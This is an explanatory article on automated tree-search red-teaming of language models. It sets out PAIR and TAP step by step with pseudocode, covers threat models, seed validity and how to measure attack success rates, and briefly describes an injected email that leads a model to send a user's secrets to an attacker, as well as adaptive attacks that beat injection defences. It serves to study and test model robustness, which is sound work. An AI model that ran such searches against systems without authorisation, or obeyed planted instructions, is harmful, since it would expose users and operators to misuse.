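# Tree-search red-teaming of language models: running the search, capping attempts and interpreting the result

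## What a tree-search red-team test is

A tree-search red-team test is an automated way to estimate how easily a determined person could make a language model misbehave. One language model writes adversarial prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third model or a simpler classifier scores the answers. The search program keeps the most promising prompts, has the first model write variations on them, and repeats the cycle until a reply counts as a success or the budget runs out. AI companies use such searches for measurement. Google's technical report on its Gemini models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives success rates for several automated attacks, including a tree search named TAP.

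### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red-teaming a system means attacking it to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour.

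Most of these tests look for jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets around the restrictions on the model's output, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. A prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence inside a document can work as a command. NIST calls the injection indirect when the attacker takes no part in the conversation but plants that sentence in material the model will read later, such as a web page. *Gemini 2.5* describes a test for indirect injection in which an attacker sends the user an email that prompts Gemini to send the user's secrets to the attacker's address.

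A tree search can look for jailbreaks or injections, which usually harm different people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) associates jailbreaks with content that is harmful to the public, and injections with damage to a particular user, through leaked data or actions the user never asked for.

The usual measure is the attack success rate. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the share of adversarial queries in a test set with which the model complies. The survey also notes that some studies judge compliance by looking for stock refusal phrases, while others use a language model as the judge. A search adds a further ambiguity, because the same run has a much higher success rate per harmful request than per prompt sent.

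### Static and adaptive tests

In the simplest red-team test, the tester collects prompts that worked against earlier models, sends each one to the new model and counts the failures. Anyone can repeat the test and use it to compare two models. But the test is static, because the tester chooses the prompts without seeing how the new model and its defences respond. In an adaptive test, the next prompt depends on the result of the previous one.

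Real attackers adapt. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that a fixed collection of prompts doesn't account for this, and so may substantially understate the risk. An adaptive attacker who gets a refusal has used one attempt and learned something about what to change. A low score on a static list is also hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or its developer may have blocked those particular strings.

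Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The contrast with static attacks is clearest for two defences against prompt injection: Spotlighting, which uses delimiters to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search-based attack on the same benchmark succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The team picked the attack it expected to work best on each defence and warned against comparing the defences, so the results are evidence about static testing, not a ranking.

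Extra attempts do not explain the whole gap. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares automated attacks on the same defences with and without adaptation to the defence. Adaptation raised the success rate of Actor Critic, an attack that rewrites an injection in increasingly persuasive language, from 18% to 82% against Spotlighting, while the number of queries fell from 31,720 to 3,640. Against a defence that relies on in-context learning (examples placed in the model's prompt), adaptation raised TAP's success rate from 68% to 98% with the same 1,620 queries. TAP gained less against Spotlighting, rising from 75% to 82%.

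Some published gaps between static and adaptive attack success rates overstate the effect of adapting the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success rates against some defences are low in static tests but reach up to 50% under adaptive attack. The static figure covers 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all of them required too many resources, so the adaptive figure covers a subset of 40 that the researchers selected as vulnerable. Some of the difference must come from that selection.

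Researchers use "adaptive" in a weaker and a stronger sense, and a reader of test results has to know which one applies. In the weaker sense, any search that rewrites its prompts after a refusal is adaptive. Nasr and colleagues use the stronger sense, in which the attacker also studies the defence, changes strategy to suit it and has no artificial limit on computing power. A generic tree search on a small budget does not meet that standard, and they name TAP as an example. Attacks can still succeed on a modest budget. The second key update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had 10 attempts.

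### A tree with two rounds

Suppose a company restricts its recipe assistant to cooking and wants to know whether a user could get it to write a poem about trains. The assistant is the *target*. The request for the poem is the *seed*, the starting point of the search. An *attacker model* proposes prompts, and an *evaluator* scores the replies from 1 to 10 by how close they come to a poem about trains.

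```
seed: a poem about trains
├── A    score 5
│   ├── A1   score 4
│   └── A2   score 5
└── B    score 3
    ├── B1   score 2
    └── B2   score 10
```

In the first round the attacker model proposes prompts A and B, and the program sends both to the target. The target answers A with a recipe for dining-car soup, which mentions a train, and B with a refusal that rhymes. Each prompt, with its reply and score, is a *node*. The nodes that can still be extended make up the *frontier*, which now contains A and B. In the second round the attacker model reads the history of each node and proposes two new prompts, called children, for each, and the program sends all four. One of B's children, B2, produces the poem. A *success judge*, which may be the evaluator again, a separate model, a rule or a person, confirms that the reply counts as a success. The *campaign*, one complete search on one seed,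 ends after six *attempts*, or queries to the target.

A was ahead after the first round, so a program that kept only the leader would have tried only A1 and A2 in the second round and found nothing. This is the reason to keep more than one node. But the tree grows quickly if nothing is deleted. With two children per node, the tenth round alone takes 1,024 attempts and the whole tree 2,046. If the program keeps only the best two nodes after each round, ten rounds take at most 38 attempts. Deleting nodes so that they use no more queries is called *pruning*. Three numbers describe the shape of the tree: the *branching factor* b (children per node, here 2), the *width* w (nodes kept per round, also 2) and the *depth* d (the maximum number of rounds).

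### From generated questions to a tree of attacks

Researchers brought the components together between early 2022 and the end of 2023. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write test questions for a target model and a classifier to flag the target's offensive replies. Half a million questions to a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Researchers still used human testers as well, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's manual red-teaming.

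In the basic version of the Perez procedure, the replies did not affect later questions. The team also tried training the question-writer on the classifier's scores, and the most aggressive variant drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the same word. It kept exploiting one weakness, which is a risk in any search guided by a score.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put feedback inside the individual attack. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), is a loop:

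1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, along with an assessment of how it improves on earlier ones.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If so, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker model's conversation history, and the loop starts again.

Only the attacker model can see earlier attempts. The target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation, so earlier attempts can't make it more cautious, and the attacker can't use several turns to gradually weaken its refusals.

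A single PAIR thread is a chain, a tree in which every node has one child. Chao and colleagues ran 30 threads in parallel on each seed, each at most three rounds deep, so each seed got at most 90 attempts. They had found that many short threads worked better than a few long ones. However, the threads do not share information, so a promising thread gets no more attempts than an unpromising one.

PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 seeds against the open model Vicuna, 48% against a version of GPT-4 and none against Claude 2.1. These models are long out of date, so the figures are now useful mainly for showing how to read such results. The "twenty queries" in the title is a rough guide. Successful campaigns took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4. GCG, an earlier method that needs access to the model's internals, used about 256,000 queries per seed on the open models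 it could attack. The PAIR averages exclude failed campaigns. If each of the 12 failed campaigns against Vicuna ran to its limit of 90 queries, the whole test took about 1,960 queries for 88 successes. The success rate was then 88% per seed and about 4.5% per attempt.

Branching had already appeared in work unrelated to attacks. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treated problem-solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions, an idea Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed from the 1950s. GPT-4 proposed the next steps and judged which partial solutions deserved more work. One task was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% when reasoning step by step, 45% with a tree search that kept one partial solution per step, and 74% with a search that kept five. The search that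 kept five also beat taking the best of 100 independent step-by-step answers, which solved 49%.

In that game, a partial solution gives a good hint of whether it can succeed. If the remaining numbers are far too small, for example, it can't. It is much less clear that a failed jailbreak gives an equally good hint. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Tree of Attacks* that writing a jailbreak does not break down into intermediate steps. Every node in their tree is a complete prompt, and its children are revisions of it, not continuations. Their December 2023 method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), adds branching and pruning to PAIR's loop. PAIR is the special case of TAP with b = 1 and no pruning.

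TAP is now three years old, but people still build on it. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) starts from TAP and describes it as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. Other recent work changes what a node is. In *TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacks models that handle both images and text, each node is a strategy instead of a prompt. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) search over conversations, with one exchange per node, because behaviours such as sycophancy or blackmail often surface only after several turns, where a fixed set of prompts is unlikely to reach them.

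### The best possible attacker

A company that tests its model wants to know how it will fare against later attackers, some of whom will be more skilled or more patient than the search program. Nasr and colleagues state the strictest standard, which judges a defence by how well it holds up against the strongest possible attacker. To apply that standard, testers need a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they can access and what resources they have. The *worst-case success* is the success rate of the best attacker who fits that description. Nobody can test with that attacker directly, so a tree search is meant to approximate it by concentrating a limited number of attempts where they look most likely to succeed.

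There are reasons to be cautious about using the success rate of such a search to infer what the best possible attacker could do. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". An attacker model also explores only the kinds of prompt it tends to write. Perez and colleagues limited their conclusion accordingly in 2022, writing that if no test case draws a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested.

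A low attack success rate can reflect the target model's limited capability. TAP and Actor Critic did worse against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than against the larger Flash, and *Gemini 2.5* attributes the difference to Flash-Lite's lower capability rather than greater resilience.

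## Defining the attacker, the seed requests and success

Before running a search, a team must define the threat model, choose the seed requests and decide which replies count as a success. Two teams can run the same search on the same model and get very different success rates because they made these decisions differently. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the general point that a measured rate of harmful replies depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

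### The probabilistic threat model

Threat models in computer security usually describe an attacker in words. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) adds probabilities, so that the threat model also defines what a success rate is supposed to measure. This probabilistic threat model has three parts, and a tester has to replace each with something usable.

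| Part of the threat model | What it specifies | What the tester uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Which replies to a given request count as undesirable | A success judge |
| Goal distribution | Which harmful requests the attacker might make, and how likely each one is | A set of seeds |
| Conditions | The attacker's access, information, resources and other constraints | A protocol: the search program, its settings and its limits |

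The success criteria represent the correct verdict on every reply, such as an expert's ruling on whether it breaks company policy. Testers can rarely get expert rulings on thousands of replies, so they use a judge that approximates them. They also use a sample of requests, because nobody has a list of every request an attacker might make.

The threat model defines a probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, α. For a tree search, α and the attack success rate (ASR) are:

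```
α   = probability that a campaign under the stated conditions,
      on a request drawn at random from the goal distribution,
      gets at least one reply that meets the success criteria

ASR = seeds on which the judge accepted at least one reply
      ---------------------------------------------------
                     all seeds tested
```

Statisticians call α the estimand, the quantity someone wants to know, and the ASR an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial. If 65% of the patients who took a new drug survived for three years, the 65% describes only those patients, but a doctor wants to know how likely future patients are to survive.

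The ASR can differ from α because the seeds do not represent the goals well, the judge makes errors, or the protocol departs from the stated conditions. Testing more seeds reduces random sampling error but does not correct any of these problems. The number of attempts is part of the conditions, so success rates after one attempt and after a hundred are estimates of different quantities.

An accurate estimate of α can also be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

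### What counts as a success

Researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require a substantive attempt to answer, or a reply that achieves the request's harmful purpose. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) cite this lack of a standard as one reason they sometimes couldn't reproduce published success rates.

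The definition of success can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three models. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases. When a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was specific and convincing, the attack succeeded in 4 cases (2.7%). For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 replies that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but is no use to an attacker.

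A written rubric can separate questions that a yes-or-no verdict combines. Maple and colleagues give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. A reply can condemn a crime and still explain how to commit it. A separate document lists which scores count as a violation for each type of harm, so MLCommons can change its thresholds without rewriting the rubric.

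Some tests define success so that a text search can detect it, with no need for judgement. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the tester puts an invented secret in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and the attacker succeeds when that exact string appears in a reply. This narrow definition excludes replies that reveal the secret in a paraphrase or with its letters reversed.

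An agent takes actions as well as writing text, so the tester must also decide how far an attack has to get to count as a success. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web agents, which distinguishes between diverting the agent from the user's task and completing the attacker's task. An agent that starts following a planted instruction and then gets stuck has been diverted but hasn't completed the attacker's task.

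### What the attacker can see and change

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the prompt would affect the output.
- Black-box with output scores: the attacker sees the reply and the probabilities that the model gave to possible words.
- Black-box, text only: the attacker sees the reply and nothing else.

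PAIR and TAP use only text, which is what an ordinary chatbot user gets. Output scores would give a search more information, because they could show that a new prompt had made a refusal less likely even when the model still refused, which the text of the refusal wouldn't reveal.

These labels don't fully define what an attacker can do. *SoK* (2026) covers both white-box and black-box attacks, but assumes that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model or pre-fill its reply (write the opening words for it). This keeps the focus on weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can do both, so results under these assumptions are a poor guide to what that person could achieve.

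In a prompt injection test, the threat model must also specify where the attacker can write. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that can change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a small set of unimportant files, but not privileged files such as the user's instructions to the agent. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. Without these checks, a search could succeed by editing something no real attacker could reach.

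GPT-Red sometimes has access to more information than a real attacker would, including the full record of what the target did and the probabilities it assigned to its words. The author of a malicious web page would normally have neither. This extra access may be a sensible way to make up for a tester's limited time. It also makes a failed search more reassuring, but a successful one may overstate what an outsider could do.

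Testers also have to decide how much computing power and how many queries to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure. A search with an attempt cap measures only the success of an attacker who stops after K queries.

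### The bare model or the whole product

The target may be a model on its own or a product built around it, with a system prompt, input and output filters, and perhaps per-account rate limits. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark to work on either, since it needs only a way to send prompts and read replies. They expect systems with guardrails to resist attacks better than bare models, and to do better when the underlying model is more robust.

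A test of the whole product is the better guide to what its users can do today. But its result can go out of date as soon as someone adjusts a filter, and it won't apply to another company that builds on the same model with different filters or none. A test of the bare model is more useful to that company. Developers with enough time can run both tests to see how much of the protection comes from the filters.

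The specification has to record the target's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues list the system prompt, the maximum length of a reply and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A model may refuse a request at one temperature and sometimes comply at another, so a test at the wrong setting may not show how the model behaves in the product people use.

### Seeds that ask for nothing forbidden

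A seed is valid if a reply that fully complied with it would meet the success criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues found a serious validity problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, 10 for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies forbid. The set comes from a large comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues.

The baseline success rate, measured by sending each prompt to the model once without modification, was suspiciously high. It ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it was 0.8 or more. This could mean either that the models were strikingly unsafe or that many of the prompts weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that many were harmless. One in the Adult Content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading.

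The auditors then compared the 10 prompts in the Political Activities category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with only 1 of them would clearly have broken the policy. Another 7 were borderline, and 2 were clearly not violations. Many were questions about whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as generate campaign materials, and a model that answers "yes, what is the campaign about?" hasn't produced any. In the example replies the auditors looked at, Llama 3 had refused the one prompt where complying would clearly have been a violation.

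Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated this as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat an explicit prohibition. But only one prompt was a clear violation, and it could contribute at most 0.10 to the rate. The rest must have come from prompts where compliance may have been fine.

Invalid seeds are especially misleading in a tree search. The target answers the innocent question, the judge accepts the answer, and the campaign ends in success after one or two attempts, which makes the attack look efficient. Sending each seed once without modification exposes many of these cases, but some of the seeds that the target answers are valid requests it should have refused, so they shouldn't all be discarded. Comparing models can help distinguish the two. On the 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used, the baseline under their stricter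 judge was zero for Llama 2 and Qwen3 but 24% for Vicuna. Because the same requests failed on the other two models, Vicuna's weak safeguards are a more likely explanation than bad seeds. Someone still has to read the seeds to check that they are valid.

A seed can also be impossible. If an agent has no tool that could break the rule in question, the search will fail however vulnerable the agent is, and the success rate will be too low. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) checks for this by requiring every threat seed to allow at least one available tool call that would violate the policy. This requirement and checks on harmless seeds together removed 948 of 6,603 candidates, about 14%.

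Maple and colleagues selected prompts through automatic screening followed by human review. They sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 AI systems and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. They ranked these by how many systems replied safely and took the top 75 in each of 11 categories. Two reviewers then chose 24 per category, 264 in all, favouring short, direct requests with a clear harmful purpose. They left out a twelfth category, specialised advice, because the only possible violation there was a missing disclaimer, and a person who attempts a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

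The screening gives good evidence that each seed can produce a harmful reply and that most systems treat the seed as harmful. But it drops every request that all 12 systems refused, probably including some of the most dangerous ones. The success rate therefore applies to requests near the edge of what current models refuse, and may well be higher than the rate for harmful requests in general.

### Seeds that are too much alike

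Fifty valid seeds can still be a small test. Kaur notes that benchmark authors tend to generate prompts from a modest number of templates, so prompts from the same template succeed or fail together. If 50 seeds come from 5 templates, a model that has learned to refuse those 5 patterns will look safe. Repeated templates also weaken any statistical bound based on the number of seeds.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Measured by shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks cover a narrow region, but they may still resemble real attacks, since the real queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts. Until one exists, the goal distribution is partly a guess, and the tester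 should state it.

*MMJailBench* (2026) used a language model to measure how similar its harmful requests were in meaning, and human reviewers removed near-duplicates, leaving 272. To find gaps in coverage, *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) places each test in a grid of 12 risks by 9 capabilities. Prompt injection, for example, can appear as a failure to follow the right instructions or as one that occurs only in some languages. The grid has 108 cells, so 50 seeds would leave more than half of them empty, and a reader can see which ones.

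Zhang and colleagues also store an expected failure and a judging rubric with every seed, which defines success for that seed before the search begins. Their program chooses what to test next instead of working through a fixed list, and it favours areas where it has already found failures. In one run of 99 rounds, 58 of the 87 tests after the initial scan went to just two risk categories. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate then depends on which tests the program chose, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading it as the rate in real use. A tester who wants to estimate α has to fix the seeds, or at least the rule for drawing them, before seeing any results.

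The attack's starting point can narrow coverage too. *AutoPI* (2026) compares two ways to use 529 attempts on a prompt injection benchmark. Reworking one strong template broke 67.0% of the scenarios, and its successes used 20 of 34 known techniques. A sweep across all the techniques broke only 42.9% but succeeded with 31 of them. A developer who saw only the results with the higher success rate would have missed about a third of the techniques that worked.

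Success rates may not be comparable between categories, even when coverage is good. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories, so a model may face a much easier test on adult content than on hate speech. A higher attack success rate in one category may only mean that its seeds were easier for the attacker.

### A specification for 50 seeds

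Suppose the company with the recipe assistant wants to know how easily a persistent user could get the assistant to do something other than help with cooking. Its logs contain thousands of off-topic requests from the past month. The testers sort these into ten categories, such as poems, homework and travel plans, and draw candidates at random from each. Two staff members read the candidates. They reject "Can you write poems?" because the assistant can truthfully say yes without breaking a rule. They also reject a request for a poem about bread because they can't agree on whether it counts as cooking. The testers keep drawing until they have 50 seeds, then write down the rest of the test.

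| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Target | The assistant as customers use it, with its current model version, system prompt, output filter and temperature |
| Attacker's access | An ordinary account; text only; every attempt starts a new conversation |
| Goal distribution | Last month's clearly off-topic requests, with the ten categories weighted equally |
| Seeds | 50, five per category; ten others for adjusting the search, which do not count towards the result |
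| Success criteria | The reply supplies the off-topic content in usable form; a rhyming refusal does not count |
| Success judge | A language model with a written rubric; a person confirms each success before the campaign stops |
| Attacker model | One named model with fixed instructions |
| Node | A complete prompt, which the attacker model revises to make its children |
| Evaluator | A separate model that scores replies from 1 to 10 |
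| Pruning | Keep the highest-scoring nodes; break ties at random |
| Tree shape | b = 4, w = 4, d = 7 |
| Attempt cap | K = 100 queries to the target per seed |
| Campaigns | One per seed |
| Baseline | Each seed once, unmodified, before the search; reported separately |
| Positive control | The same search on an older version that customers often talked into writing poems |
| Result | Share of the 50 seeds with a confirmed success |

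The testers use the ten extra seeds to choose the attack settings and leave them out of the results, so that they don't tune the search to the same seeds they use to measure it. Maple and colleagues did the same with about 15 prompts.

The first round uses 4 attempts and each of the other six uses 16, which adds up to the cap of 100. The whole test therefore takes at most 5,000 attempts, plus 50 for the baseline.

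If the search succeeds on 20 seeds, the attack success rate is 40%. This estimates the probability that this search, with 100 attempts, would get the assistant to fulfil an off-topic request from that month's logs, with every category counting equally. It does not measure the share of customers who misuse the assistant, and a more skilled attacker with the same account might do better. Adding 50 more seeds from the same logs would make the estimate more precise, but if the company removes the filter, doubles the cap or switches to another attacker model, it will be estimating a different probability.

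## Running the basic search step by step

Once a test has a target, seeds and a definition of success, a search program uses them to generate attempts. The reference procedure is TAP, which Mehrotra and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024.

### The procedure

The search starts from a root node, which contains the seed and an empty history. Each round has four steps:

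1. For every node in the frontier, the attacker model writes b new prompts.
2. The evaluator reads each new prompt and decides whether it still asks for what the seed asks for. The program deletes the prompts that don't, before they use up any queries to the target.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 10 (a full answer to the seed). A 10 ends the search.
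4. If no reply scored 10, the program keeps the w nodes with the highest scores and deletes the others. The survivors are the frontier for the next round.

The search gives up after d rounds. In pseudocode:

```
frontier = [root]                  # the seed, with an empty history

for round = 1 to d:
    candidates = []
    for each node in frontier:
        repeat b times:
            prompt = attacker(seed, node.history)
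            add to candidates: prompt, with a copy of node.history

    delete candidates that the evaluator marks off-topic
    if candidates is empty: stop with "frontier empty"

    for each candidate:
        reply = target(prompt)                     # new conversation
        score = evaluator(seed, prompt, reply)     # 1 to 10
        if score = 10: stop with "success"
        add (prompt, reply, score) to candidate.history

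    frontier = the w candidates with the highest scores

stop with "no success in d rounds"
```

The line for an empty frontier is an addition. The published pseudocode has no rule for that case.

A prompt is off-topic if it doesn't ask for what the seed asks for, even when it suits the target's intended use. If the seed asks a recipe assistant for a poem about trains, a prompt that asks for soup is off-topic. The check matters because attacker models drift from the seed's request. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the attacker model's prompts in PAIR had done so. Each of those prompts wastes a query, and the target's friendly answer gives the attacker model no useful feedback.

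In TAP, one model does both of the evaluator's jobs, with separate instructions for each. In the main results it also judges success, since a score of 10 both stops the search and counts as a success.

### The history of a node

A node's history lists every prompt on the path from the root to that node, each with the target's reply and the evaluator's score. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's history, and the search adds the child's own entry once the target has answered. As in PAIR, the attacker model works from this history, which the target doesn't see.

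Each branch has its own history, so the attacker model can pursue unrelated approaches on different branches, as Mehrotra and colleagues intended. However, it may also try an idea on one branch that has already failed on another.

Off-topic prompts never enter a history, because the program deletes their nodes first. The researchers observed that an off-topic prompt in the history made the attacker model's next prompt up to 50% more likely to be off-topic too.

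### A small tree, round by round

In this example, the seed is a request to the recipe assistant for a packing list for a ski trip, and the settings are b = 3, w = 2 and d = 4. The scores are invented.

| Round | Prompts written | Deleted as off-topic | Scores | Frontier afterwards | Attempts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C | A 2, B 4 | A, B | 2 |
| 2 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | A3 | A1 6, A2 1, B1 3, B2 3, B3 1 | A1, B2 | 7 |
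| 3 | A1a, A1b, A1c, B2a, B2b, B2c | A1a | A1b 5, A1c 7, B2a 2, B2b 10 | Search ends | 11 |

In round 1, prompt C asks for a week of chalet dinners. The assistant would have planned them, but the goal is a packing list, so the program deletes C without sending it. That leaves two nodes, and because w = 2, the program keeps both.

In round 2, A1 ranks first. B1 and B2 tie for second place with 3 points each, and a random draw keeps B2.

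In round 3, prompt B2b gets the packing list. The program sends prompts one at a time, so it stops before reaching B2c and has used 11 attempts. Many programs send a whole round at once to save time, which would have used 12. With 40 prompts in a round, the difference can be as large as 39 attempts, so a tester should state which method the program uses.

When the attacker model wrote B2b, the history contained B with its reply and score of 4, and B2 with its reply and score of 3. It did not include A1, which had the best score in the tree at that point. The scores along the successful path were 4, 3 and 10, and the search reached the 10 only because a coin toss selected B2.

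### The maximum number of attempts

The search uses the most attempts when the evaluator deletes nothing as off-topic and no reply scores 10. The frontier then grows by a factor of b each round until it reaches w, where it stays:

```
maximum attempts = sum, for r = 1 to d, of  b × min(b^(r-1), w)
```

Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10.

| Round | Nodes expanded | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
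| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 to 10 | 10 in each round | 8 × 40 = 320 |
| Total | | 340 |

The second round produces 16 nodes and the program keeps 10 of them, so every later round sends 40 prompts. The researchers also give a simpler upper limit of w × b × d = 400, which treats the first two rounds as if the frontier were already full. The more exact sum in their appendix has eleven terms, which would total 380, but their description of the method stops after d rounds, so 340 is the right figure for d = 10.

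Each attempt takes four model calls: one to the attacker, one for the off-topic check, one to the target and one to score the reply. A campaign that runs to the maximum therefore makes 1,360 model calls. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the procedure cost less than $3 per seed on the commercial models.

### Why most campaigns use far fewer

TAP sent a reported mean of 22.5 queries per seed to GPT-4 Turbo and 116.2 to Claude 3 Opus, both well below 340. These means include the seeds on which TAP failed.

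The obvious reason is early success. TAP succeeded on 84% of the seeds against GPT-4 Turbo, and a campaign that succeeds in the second round has used at most 20 attempts. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on only 60%, so more campaigns went on to the later rounds, which use more resources.

But early success can't be the whole explanation. A mean of 22.5 queries over 50 seeds is 1,125 in total. If the 8 failed campaigns against GPT-4 Turbo had each used 340, they would have used 2,720 between them. Even if every successful campaign had taken a single query, the failed ones could have averaged no more than about 135. Against Llama 2, where nearly every campaign failed, the mean was only 66.4.

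The off-topic check probably accounts for much of the rest. Suppose each new prompt has a 40% chance of staying on topic, independently of the others. The search then sends about 16 prompts in a full round instead of 40, and the frontier takes longer to fill. A campaign that never succeeds would average about 80 queries over ten rounds. That is of the same order as the Llama 2 figure, although the 40% is an assumption.

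The same pattern appears in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, which used TAP on a newer target, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Its settings of b = 3, w = 10 and d = 10 allow 249 attempts. The mean number of attempts ranged from 30, with an attacker model that succeeded on 94% of seeds, to 69, with one that succeeded on 41%. A low mean may therefore indicate either an easy target or an attacker model that rarely stays on topic. Distinguishing the two requires the success rate and the number of deleted prompts.

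### The original experiment

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on 50 requests for harmful information, which Chao and colleagues had selected from a larger benchmark. The attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the evaluator was GPT-4. The researchers ran the targets at temperature 0 where possible, so that the same prompt would get the same reply, and capped replies at 150 tokens (roughly 110 words). For comparison, they ran PAIR with the same attacker and evaluator. They also read the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one.

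| Target | Method | Success, GPT-4 as judge | Success, human judgement | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TAP | 90% | 74% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 60% | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | TAP | 84% | 76% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | PAIR | 44% | 58% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | TAP | 94% | 88% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | PAIR | 78% | 62% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | TAP | 60% | 42% | 116.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | PAIR | 24% | 22% | 55.0 |

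All four targets are obsolete, so the success rates are not evidence about current models, but the comparison between the methods is still of interest. TAP succeeded on more seeds against all four targets, regardless of who judged the replies, and it used fewer queries on the three OpenAI models. The researchers attribute this to the combination of branching and pruning.

The size of TAP's lead is less certain. On GPT-4 Turbo it was 40 percentage points when GPT-4 judged the results and 18 when humans did. The lead was also smaller under human judgement on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but larger on GPT-4o. The researchers put the automatic judge's false-negative rate at 0%, meaning that it missed no successes. That is hard to reconcile with the results for PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, where the human readers found more successes than the judge did.

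The two methods also had different query limits. Against Llama 2, PAIR never succeeded and used a mean of exactly 60.0 queries, which suggests that it stopped after 60 attempts per seed, not the 90 that Chao and colleagues allowed in their own tests. TAP could use up to 340. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged nearly twice PAIR's apparent maximum, so some of its advantage there may just come from making more attempts. On the OpenAI models, TAP used fewer queries on average than PAIR, but the averages don't show how many of its successes came after the sixtieth query.

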